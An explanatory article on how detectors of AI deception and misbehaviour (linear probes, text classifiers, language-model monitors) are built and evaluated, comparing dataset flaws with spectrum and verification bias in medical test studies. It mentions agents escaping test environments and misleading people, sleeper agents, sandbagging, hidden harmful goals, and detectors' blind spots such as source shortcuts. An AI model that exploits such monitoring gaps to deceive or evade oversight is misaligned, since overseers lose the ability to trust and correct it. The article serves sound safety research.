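# Spectrum and verification bias in datasets for deception and misbehaviour detectors

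## What are deception and misbehaviour detectors, and how is their accuracy measured?

A deception or misbehaviour detector is a system that scores an AI model's output or internal state for signs of lying, sabotage or other harmful conduct. These models are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and now also write code, run commands and carry out long tasks as agents. Developers use detectors to stop a dangerous answer while a model is still writing it, and to pick out suspicious transcripts for people to review. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) attributes the urgency of the subject to recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. To train and test a detector, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model deceived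 or misbehaved.

### What the detectors read

A text classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories. Anthropic uses such classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. An earlier version had one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. The newer one reads the whole exchange, because an answer that looks harmless by itself can be harmful when read with the question. It scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes.

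A monitor is a language model that reads a transcript and scores it for misbehaviour, often guided only by written instructions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, as a monitor. The researchers first removed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, because in their tests it contained the instruction to lie. The monitor then rated its confidence that the model in the transcript had lied from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 8 or more as a lie.

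How much a monitor can detect depends on what it is shown. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and may explicitly state a plan to deceive. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow this reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well on both measures, but the method does not test models that try to evade monitoring. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their monitors because they anticipated models whose reasoning would no longer reveal misbehaviour.

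A probe does not read text. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model, and passes it on to the next layer. These lists are the model's activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. The commonest kind, the linear probe, has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

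z = w · a + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The second formula turns the score z into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Logistic regression chooses the w and b that make the training labels most probable. The weights w can be pictured as a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an example lies. Each token gets its own score, and these are often averaged to score a whole answer.

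Such a procedure will nearly always find a direction that separates the training examples, even if their labels are random, when there are fewer examples than numbers in each activation. This was the case for Bajwa and Poesio (2026), who in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* built a deception probe from 306 true statements, each used once with an honest and once with a deceptive instruction, on a model whose activations are 4,096 numbers long. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during training and don't rely on a probe's accuracy on the examples it learned from.

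Probes take very little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, so they are useful as a first filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two cut-offs that clears examples scoring below the lower one, flags those scoring above the upper one, and sends the rest to a monitor that uses more compute. The kinds of detector are not sharply separated. One detector that Cooney and colleagues tested asks the model fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer, then classifies that answer using the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" for each question.

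### Counting the errors

Medicine has names for the things one has to keep apart here. The target condition is what the detector should find, for instance a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model itself takes to be false. The reference standard is the procedure that decides whether an example truly has the target condition, and so supplies its label. Setting the detector's verdicts against the reference standard gives four counts. In this invented case a detector has scored 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are deceptive:

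| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 99 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,801 | 9,805 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deceptive outputs that the detector flags, here 96 of 100, or 96%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate. Specificity is the share of honest outputs that the detector does not flag, here 9,801 of 9,900, or 99%. The remaining 1% is the false positive rate. Some papers report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 97.5% here.

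A person who has to act on the flags wants to know something else, namely how many of them are right. That is 96 out of 195, or 49%. The figure depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are deceptive:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If half of all outputs were deceptive, 99% of this detector's flags would be correct. If only one in a thousand were deceptive, about 9% would be correct. Test sets tend to have a proportion of deceptive outputs closer to one half. For example, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) used equal numbers of positive and negative test examples. That is a reasonable choice for comparing probes, but the share of correct flags in such a set does not predict the share in real use, where deception should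 be much rarer.

The rate of flags in use is separate from all of these measures. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, but the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed. To measure that, the researchers relied on more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks.

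All the counts in the table depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an example. A lower threshold catches more deception but raises more false alarms. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate first, often at 1%, and then report the resulting sensitivity. When examples are parts of a longer session, that rate can be measured per part or per session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) splits long sessions into chunks but sets the final threshold using whole sessions, because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work. If each chunk had a 1% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, a harmless session of 50 chunks would have a 39% chance of at least one.

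The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Scoring at random gives 0.5 on average. Bajwa and Poesio prefer this measure because different probes put their scores on different scales, so no single threshold would compare them fairly.

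A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a low false positive rate. Suppose 5% of honest answers score above every deceptive answer, and the other 95% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1% the threshold lies among the high-scoring honest answers, so the detector catches no deceptive answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure, while acknowledging that lie detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives. The best recent AUROCs leave less room for this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues report 0.987 for their strongest probe and 0.977 for the strongest monitor that saw only the agent's actions on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a hidden harmful goal alongside its proper work.

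### From training pair to headline figure

Most later work on deception probes starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Anyone can download this model's weights, which gives researchers the access to activations that a probe needs.

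Their training examples come in pairs, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. One system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The same factual statement follows each prompt as though the model had said it, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The researchers drop the last five tokens, so the text stops at "The blue whale is the", when the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. They then fit a logistic regression to predict from the activations which prompt was used. Because the statement is identical in both cases, any difference in the activations has to come from the prompt. The hope is that this difference represents an intention to deceive.

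The tests are very different from this. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on inside information and conceals it, first in a report and then when asked a follow-up question. The role-play set has 371 scenarios, according to Bajwa and Poesio, and each gives the model a character with a reason to lie and then a question that touches on that reason. The last test covers sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation of the model's abilities. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports that another language model, GPT-4o, labelled the answers as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. The paper reused the sets but left out the ambiguous answers.

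The probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across its test sets. Cooney and colleagues give its reported sensitivity as at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. This was a remarkable result for a classifier trained only on plain facts under a pair of one-line prompts, and it is the main reason so many researchers took up the method. However, the false positive rate was measured on ordinary chat answers that have nothing to do with deception, and an honest answer from a trader with something to hide may well be harder to tell from a lie.

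Cooney and colleagues then found that they could reproduce the sensitivity only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each chat answer and sets the threshold so that 1% of answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceed it. For example, 100 chat answers might include 95 that are 200 tokens long and five that are 10 tokens long, with every token in the short answers scoring high. The short answers contribute only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, which is less than 1%, so the threshold falls below their scores and the probe flags all five, a false positive rate of at least 5%.

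With the threshold corrected, sensitivity on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%. In the terms of the table above, the probe misses about 27 of 100 lies, rather than the 4 it had seemed to miss. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so they are unchanged, and the probe still ranks deceptive answers well above honest ones. But the correction weakens the claim that the probe could be used at a known false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues add that the original paper already included a warning that the choice of threshold was unstable, with small changes such as the choice of layer greatly affecting sensitivity.

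### Where the examples come from

The blue whale sentence is off-policy text because somebody else wrote it and fed it to the model. Text that the studied model generates itself is on-policy. A transcript that is on-policy for the model that generated it is therefore off-policy for every other model. Tyagi and Heimersheim used an off-policy dataset of emails that people had written, for spam detection, and an on-policy dataset of answers that Llama-3.3-70B had given under pressure to lie.

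Off-policy text is convenient because researchers can control its exact wording and reuse it with the next model, whereas models seldom deceive spontaneously when researchers are collecting examples. Almost all of the 163,016 transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues gathered are off-policy for the models they probed. Where they had models generate lies, they added off-policy transcripts to the same groups so that a probe could not use a text's origin to predict its label.

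Researchers can also get examples by deliberately training a model to have a known bad behaviour. Such a model is called a model organism. Cooney and colleagues made one that assumes every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its chain of thought that it does, then denies it in its answer. In an early success with model organisms in 2024, Anthropic researchers tested simple probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. They trained the probes on little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and the AUROCs exceeded 0.99. This result doesn't show whether probes would detect bad behaviour as easily in a model that acquired it some other way.

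Each of these methods also affects what else the labelled examples have in common. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how instructed lies are labelled in Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying answers. An answer counts as a lie if the researchers instructed the model to deceive and it answered wrongly on a statement that it otherwise gets right. Every such lie therefore comes with an instruction to lie, and a classifier that had learned to recognise the instruction would do very well on these lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Its detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROCs for uninstructed deception were between 0.53 and 0.72. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers were uninstructed,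 so an overall score would barely have shown the weakness. The gap does not prove that the detector had learned the instruction, since spontaneous deception may produce a weaker signal or be harder to label.

Examples can also be hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples needed for a proper test, because it is often unclear whether a model in a fictional scenario is deceiving anyone or just playing an assigned role. The choice of examples affects the detector as well as the test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mostly in their training data.

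People build these datasets by producing examples with a prompt, a script or a round of training, choosing which ones to keep, and labelling them. Any of these steps can introduce differences in wording, length, source or activations that correlate with the label. A classifier will use whatever separates the labels, so a detector can score well by picking up these differences instead of deception.

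## How can a study overrate a diagnostic test?

People who study medical tests also have to find examples, choose which to keep and decide which are truly positive. By the 1970s doctors had seen several tests perform very well in their first studies and then poorly in the clinic. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of these failures in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* and identified two main faults. The first was studying too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. The second was letting the test result influence the final diagnosis, or the diagnosis influence the reading of the test.

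### The blood test for bowel cancer

One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) test. CEA is a protein that bowel tumours release into the blood, and in 1969 researchers found a way to measure it there. They tried the test on 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that levels were high in 35 of them, a sensitivity of 97%, and much lower in healthy people and in people with various other conditions. Phil Gold, who had helped to discover the protein, later wrote with Goldenberg in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)* that, despite warnings, news soon spread that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand".

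The test was much worse at detecting earlier cancers. Doctors graded these tumours from Dukes stage A (confined to the bowel wall) to stage D (spread to distant organs). Livingstone, Hampson and colleagues (1974), in *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in the Diagnosis and Management of Colorectal Carcinoma*, tested 137 patients before surgery. The test was positive in 14% of patients with stage A tumours, 54% with stage B, 60% with stage C and 79% with stage D. It therefore missed about six in seven stage A cancers, which surgery has the best chance of curing.

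The test also gave false alarms. Gold and Goldenberg report raised levels of CEA or similar substances in over 90% of people with chronic liver disease and half of those with acute liver disease. Doctors stopped using the test to screen for bowel cancer or diagnose it, though they still use it after surgery to check whether the cancer has returned.

More recent figures show the same pattern. *Circulating tumor DNA methylation marker MYO1-G for diagnosis and monitoring of colorectal cancer* reports that the CEA test was positive in 28% of patients with stage II cancer, 41% with stage III and 66.5% with stage IV. Its specificity was 97% in normal controls, but this doesn't show how often the test would raise a false alarm in people with liver disease.

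The 1969 sensitivity figure was fairly accurate for people with advanced cancer, but it was a mistake to expect the test to perform as well in everyone else who might take it.

### Known cases or a consecutive series

In a case-control study, researchers run the test on two separately recruited groups, people who have a disease and people who do not. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) describes the two groups as entering through different "gates". In a consecutive series, researchers instead enrol everyone who arrives with a certain complaint, such as chest pain, before anyone knows who has the disease. In the ideal version, described in *Recognising Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests Part 1* (Hall, Kea and Wang, 2019), every participant gets both the test and the reference standard, and the researchers compare the results blind.

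A case-control study cannot directly show what share of positive results are correct, because the researchers choose the base rate. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the example of a study of spinal epidural abscess, a dangerous infection next to the spinal cord. The study compared 63 patients who had an abscess with 126 who had spine pain for other reasons. Five of the 63 and one of the 126 had the "classic triad" of fever, spine pain and neurological problems. The study reported that 83% of patients with the triad (five of six) had an abscess, but that figure depends on having one abscess patient for every two controls. If one in a hundred patients with spine pain had an abscess, the same sensitivity and specificity would make the figure about 9%.

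The design also tends to bring in clear-cut patients, which changes the sensitivity and specificity themselves. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with an invented test for bacterial infection. One study takes 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. Adjusting for the base rate doesn't remove the discrepancy. With a base rate of 10%, a family doctor would conclude from the first study that 78% of positive results are correct, and from the second that 50% are.

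Case-control studies may be the only practical way to study a rare disease, and Rutjes thinks their unusual mix of patients can be an advantage when a test is first evaluated. If a test can't distinguish advanced cancer from good health, there is little reason to keep evaluating it. Many deception datasets also have two gates, since one prompt produces the lies and another produces the honest answers.

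### Five kinds of bias

Kohn and colleagues sort the errors of diagnostic studies into five groups and work out which way each shifts sensitivity and specificity. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) gives a fuller version of the same scheme.

Spectrum bias arises when the mix of easy and hard cases in a study differs from the mix in practice. Severe cases are easier to detect, so a study with too many of them overstates sensitivity. Very healthy controls rarely cause false alarms, so too many of them overstate specificity. A study can also understate sensitivity if it has too many mild cases, or understate specificity if it has too many healthy people who resemble the sick. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for acute heart failure in breathless patients. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically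 weak heart but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. The test's specificity was 76%, but it would have been about 82% without those 72 patients.

Leaving out unclear examples has a similar effect. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg found a sensitivity of 100% and a combined specificity of 95%, but they enrolled patients when it was convenient and may have dropped unclear scans. A third study, which enrolled consecutive patients and made the operator decide every time, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Newman and Kohn expect sensitivity and specificity also to rise when researchers drop people whose true diagnosis remains uncertain. Yoo and Skapars did something similar when they left out the answers that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous.

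Partial verification bias occurs when a study checks the true diagnosis of only some people, and the test result affects which ones. In an extreme example, a study of 1,366 children used the state of the removed appendix as its reference standard, so it included only children who had had the operation. Pain in the lower right abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% for appendicitis but a specificity of only 5%, which would make it worthless as a sign. But surgeons rarely remove the appendix of a child who doesn't have this pain, so the study left out nearly all the children without it. Some of them would have had appendicitis and others would not, so leaving them out raised the measured sensitivity and lowered the measured specificity.

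Researchers can instead include the unchecked patients and wait to see whether they become ill, but then the study has two reference standards. If the test result influences which one a patient gets, and the two can disagree, the study has differential verification bias. Newman and Kohn give the example of intussusception, in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. Children with a positive ultrasound had a contrast enema, an X-ray procedure that shows the problem directly, while doctors only observed most of those with a negative one. Ultrasound detected 37 of the 40 known cases, a sensitivity of 93%. But if nine of the 86 children under observation had an intussusception that cleared up by itself, enemas would have found those cases too, and the sensitivity would have been 37 out of 49, or 76%.

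A study can overrate a test when it checks positive results immediately, for example with an enema, but checks negative results by follow-up. If the disease can clear up by itself, the enema confirms a positive result and the child's later recovery seems to confirm a negative one, so both sensitivity and specificity come out too high. Both come out too low if the disease only becomes detectable during the follow-up, as a fast-growing tumour might, because a positive result then looks like a false alarm and a negative one like a miss.

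A large study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, illustrates both kinds of verification bias. Its reference standard was an angiogram, an X-ray of the lung's arteries that carries some risk. Doctors performed it on 92% of patients with more suspicious scans but only 69% of the others. Among patients with a successful angiogram, the specificity was 52%, counting both "high" and "intermediate" scans as positive. The researchers also spent a year following 150 untreated patients who had less suspicious scans and no usable angiogram, and none developed an evident clot. Including them as patients without clots raises the specificity to 63%. Jaeschke and colleagues prefer the larger group because they consider a clot clinically unimportant if it does no harm during a year without treatment. Kohn and colleagues are more cautious because angiograms might have revealed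 clots in some of the patients who were followed.

Incorporation bias occurs when the test under study helps to decide who counts as ill. It raises both measured sensitivity and measured specificity. For example, one common definition of acute pancreatitis requires two of three features, one of which is a high blood level of the enzymes amylase or lipase. A study that uses this definition will overstate how well these enzymes detect pancreatitis. The heart failure study had a less obvious form of this bias. The two cardiologists who made the final diagnosis did not see the blood test under study, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. According to Kohn and colleagues, this shows only that the cardiologists gave a lot of weight to heart size. A monitor could look better than it is for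 the same reason, if the judge that supplies the labels relies on the same chain of thought that the monitor reads.

Even an independent reference standard can be wrong, and the effect depends on whether the test makes the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, the standard's mistakes are counted against the test, so its sensitivity and specificity both look too low. If the two tend to fail on the same examples, the shared errors count as successes and both figures usually look too high. One figure can also look too high while the other looks too low. Researchers examined 212 patients with coughing fits and concluded that 27 had whooping cough. The traditional bacterial culture had found eight of these and a newer genetic test ten, so the genetic test's true sensitivity was 37%. Measured against the culture, its sensitivity was 62.5%, because it detected five of the culture's eight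 cases. Its other five detections were also correct but would count as false alarms, lowering its specificity from 100% to about 97.5%.

Newman and Kohn describe a contest in which AI programs tried to detect the spread of breast cancer on 129 microscope slides. The best program reached an AUROC of 0.994, while a pathologist who spent 30 hours on the slides reached 0.966. The reference standard depended partly on the judgement of other pathologists. If they made mistakes, the labels on the training slides would have contained the same kinds of mistake, and a program that learned to repeat them would have scored higher as a result.

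### How large are the effects?

To compare flawed studies with better ones, researchers often use the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition, divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a ratio of (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2), or 16, whatever the base rate. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the ratio in studies with a particular flaw divided by the ratio in studies of the same test without it. A flaw with a relative ratio of 3 would raise the 80% test's ratio from 16 to 48, so its sensitivity and specificity could both appear to be about 87%.

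Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) aimed to check and extend a 1999 analysis by Lijmer and colleagues, which covered 218 evaluations of tests. The 1999 analysis found a relative ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that compared sick people with a separate control group. The relative ratio was 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) for studies that used different reference standards for positive and negative test results, and 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) for studies whose assessors knew the test result when they interpreted the reference standard.

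Rutjes and colleagues used a separate set of 487 studies, only one of which had no design flaws. They also allowed the effect of each flaw to differ from test to test, which gives wider but more realistic intervals. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had the highest relative ratio, 4.9, but there were only five of them and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. Those five covered two tests, and the overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The other 37 case-control studies had a relative ratio of 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4). This suggests that choosing extreme cases inflates estimates more than sampling cases and controls separately does, although the intervals are too wide to be sure.

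The evidence was stronger for some flaws with smaller estimated effects. The relative ratio was 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) for studies that did not enrol patients consecutively and 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) for those that collected data retrospectively. It was also 1.6 for differential verification, but with an interval from 0.9 to 2.9. Accuracy was lower in studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than by their symptoms, with a relative ratio of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9).

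Partial verification seemed to have almost no effect, at 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7). But the odds ratio is a poor measure for detecting this effect. If researchers check only a random tenth of the people with negative results, the counts of true negatives and false negatives both shrink to a tenth, which cancels out in the formula. Sensitivity can then be much too high and specificity much too low while the odds ratio stays the same. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Whiting and colleagues, 2013) covers evidence on sensitivity and specificity as well as overall accuracy. There was consistent evidence for effects of partial verification, differential verification, case-control design, the choice of reference standard, and the prevalence and severity of disease. The effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

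None of these ratios can be used to correct results for deception detectors, because the same flaw has such different effects even among medical tests. Knowing the likely direction of a bias is more useful. Kohn and colleagues mention a study of X-rays for finding faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The surgeons who made the final diagnosis had used the X-rays, which should have raised the measured sensitivity. It was still too low, so one can believe that normal X-rays don't rule out a fault. Similarly, a detector that did badly at separating blatant lies from harmless chat would be unlikely to do better on harder material.

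### From patients to transcripts

Most parts of a diagnostic study have a fairly close counterpart in a detector study:

| Medical study | Detector study |
|---|---|
| Patient | Transcript, or a single answer |
| Disease | Target condition, such as a knowing falsehood |
| Test under study | Probe, text classifier or monitor |
| Recruitment | Prompting a model and filtering its outputs |
| Biopsy or other reference standard | Human or model judge, or a rule based on the prompt |
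| Severe case | Blatant lie told on instruction |
| Healthy volunteer | Ordinary chat answer |
| Patient with a similar illness | Honest mistake, or an honest answer from a model with a reason to lie |
| Follow-up without a biopsy | Waiting to see whether a user complains or harm comes to light |
| Patients at the clinic | Outputs in real use |

Detector researchers have some freedoms that doctors lack. They can run a model a hundred times on the same prompt, or change the prompt one phrase at a time and see whether the detector's score changes with the deception or with the wording. Doctors can't examine the same patient with and without cancer on the same day, but the pairs of honest and dishonest instructions behind Apollo's probe come close to that comparison. Checking an unflagged transcript takes time or compute but carries none of the risk of an angiogram, so researchers can check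 a random sample of all transcripts. Newman and Kohn point out that if a study has checked a random half of the people with negative results, counting each of those people twice is enough to correct the bias.

A thousand answers resampled from twenty prompts are less informative than a thousand separate patients, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

A more serious difficulty is the lack of an agreed reference standard. A pathologist can look at a tumour under a microscope, but to identify a knowing falsehood, researchers have to infer what the model takes to be true from its other answers or its behaviour. They may also disagree about what counts as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda ask whether a model in a fictional scenario is deceiving anyone, and the answer depends partly on the definition. The definition also affects a test's accuracy. In Newman and Kohn's example,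 a prenatal scan for a missing nasal bone had a sensitivity of 69% for Down syndrome but 52% for any chromosomal abnormality, on the same set of scans. Many psychiatric diagnoses are similarly hard to define and verify. For such cases, Newman and Kohn suggest asking which decision the test is meant to help with, and looking for whatever predicts how patients will respond to treatment. For a deception detector, that might mean asking whether its flags help reviewers find conduct they would want to stop.

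A language model could change in response to a detector, whereas measuring CEA doesn't make a tumour release less of it. The model is particularly likely to change if developers use the detector's scores in training or discard versions that it flags. Either practice could favour deception that the detector misses, and the sensitivity measured earlier would then no longer apply. Developers also replace their models often, so a detector may soon be used on outputs unlike those in its original test.

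The CEA test's chemistry determined what it measured, so an unrepresentative group of patients could distort the estimate of its accuracy but not change the test itself. Researchers fit most detectors, such as probes and text classifiers, to labelled examples, so a poor choice of examples can also change what the detector responds to.

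## Can a detector learn which dataset an example came from?

A classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a training example came from. This becomes a shortcut when one dataset contains mostly deceptive examples and another mostly honest ones, because the source then predicts the label.

### Two sources and one score

Suppose a researcher combines two sources. Source A has 90 deceptive and 10 honest examples, and source B has 10 deceptive and 90 honest ones. A classifier learns to recognise the source, perhaps because A's examples all open with a fictional scenario. Based only on the source, it scores every example from A as 1 and every example from B as 0.

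The detector's AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half. In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, the deceptive example comes from A and the honest one from B, so the deceptive one scores higher. Both come from A in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs and both come from B in another 9%, so 18% of pairs are ties. In the remaining 1%, the honest example scores higher. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

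AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90

This classifier gives every example in source A the same score, so all the pairs are ties and the AUROC within that source is 0.50, which is chance level. The same is true of source B.

The result depends only on how unevenly the sources supply the two classes. If source A supplies a share p of all the deceptive examples and a share q of all the honest ones, a classifier that reads only the source has

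AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q) / 2

If each source contains a single class, p is 1 and q is 0, so the AUROC is 1. Knowing the source doesn't help distinguish the classes when p equals q.

A pooled score also hides how well a detector does within each source, because 82% of the pairs in this example compare one source with the other. A second detector might rank the two sources the same way but also order 70% of the pairs within each source correctly. It would be much more useful on either source, but its pooled AUROC would be only 0.94.

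Researchers usually test a classifier on a random part of their data that they set aside before training, but this can't reveal the problem. A random fifth of the data would contain about 18 deceptive and 2 honest examples from A, and the reverse from B, so the source would predict the label as well as it did in training and the AUROC would again be about 0.90. Cross-validation, which repeats the split until every example has been tested once, would give the same result. Collecting more examples from the same two sources would only make the estimate more precise. A random split shows whether a classifier has memorised individual examples, but this one has learned a rule that holds in the combined data and needn't hold anywhere else. To detect that, the researcher has to calculate the AUROC within each source or test the classifier on a source that wasn't in the training data.

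### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Something very similar happened with chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed signs of pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. By the formula above, ranking images by hospital alone should give an AUROC of about 0.86. The researchers ranked the test images this way and got 0.861.

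Their network scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. It had therefore learned something about pneumonia, but the 0.931 was misleading. It may have done better in Indiana than the networks trained on one hospital system, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, but the Indiana data had only 39 positive images, so all three estimates are imprecise.

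The same researchers then deliberately varied the imbalance, using training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% in both halves, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance made the network look much better at the hospitals it was trained on, but it did not improve the network's accuracy elsewhere and probably reduced it.

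A separate network identified the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital system. Within Mount Sinai, a network classified portable X-rays without error as coming from a ward or from the emergency department. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only afterwards, when they looked through the images. A researcher who calculates the AUROC "within each source" may therefore be combining several sources without knowing it.

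Many of the first COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case, because they took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Its networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. To check what the networks were using, the researchers swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image. This changed the scores far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

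The classifier is also very hard to repair when the source matches the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's school of computer science, that techniques for weakening such associations do not work here. Every patient in the first collection has COVID-19 and no patient in the second does, so the data give no way to tell "has COVID-19" from "comes from the first collection".

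### Fake reviews

Research on lies told by people has had the same problem. In 2011 Ott and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 400 flattering reviews of Chicago hotels, and took 400 real reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor. A classifier that used only single words and pairs of words told the two sets apart with 89.6% accuracy. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious and reached at most 68.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

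Part of this drop may come from the labels, because nobody outside Yelp knows how often its filter is right. The researchers reached 86% with a classifier that used the reviewers' behaviour on the site instead of the wording of their reviews. But they suspected that Yelp's filter relied on such behaviour, in which case incorporation bias would have raised the 86%.

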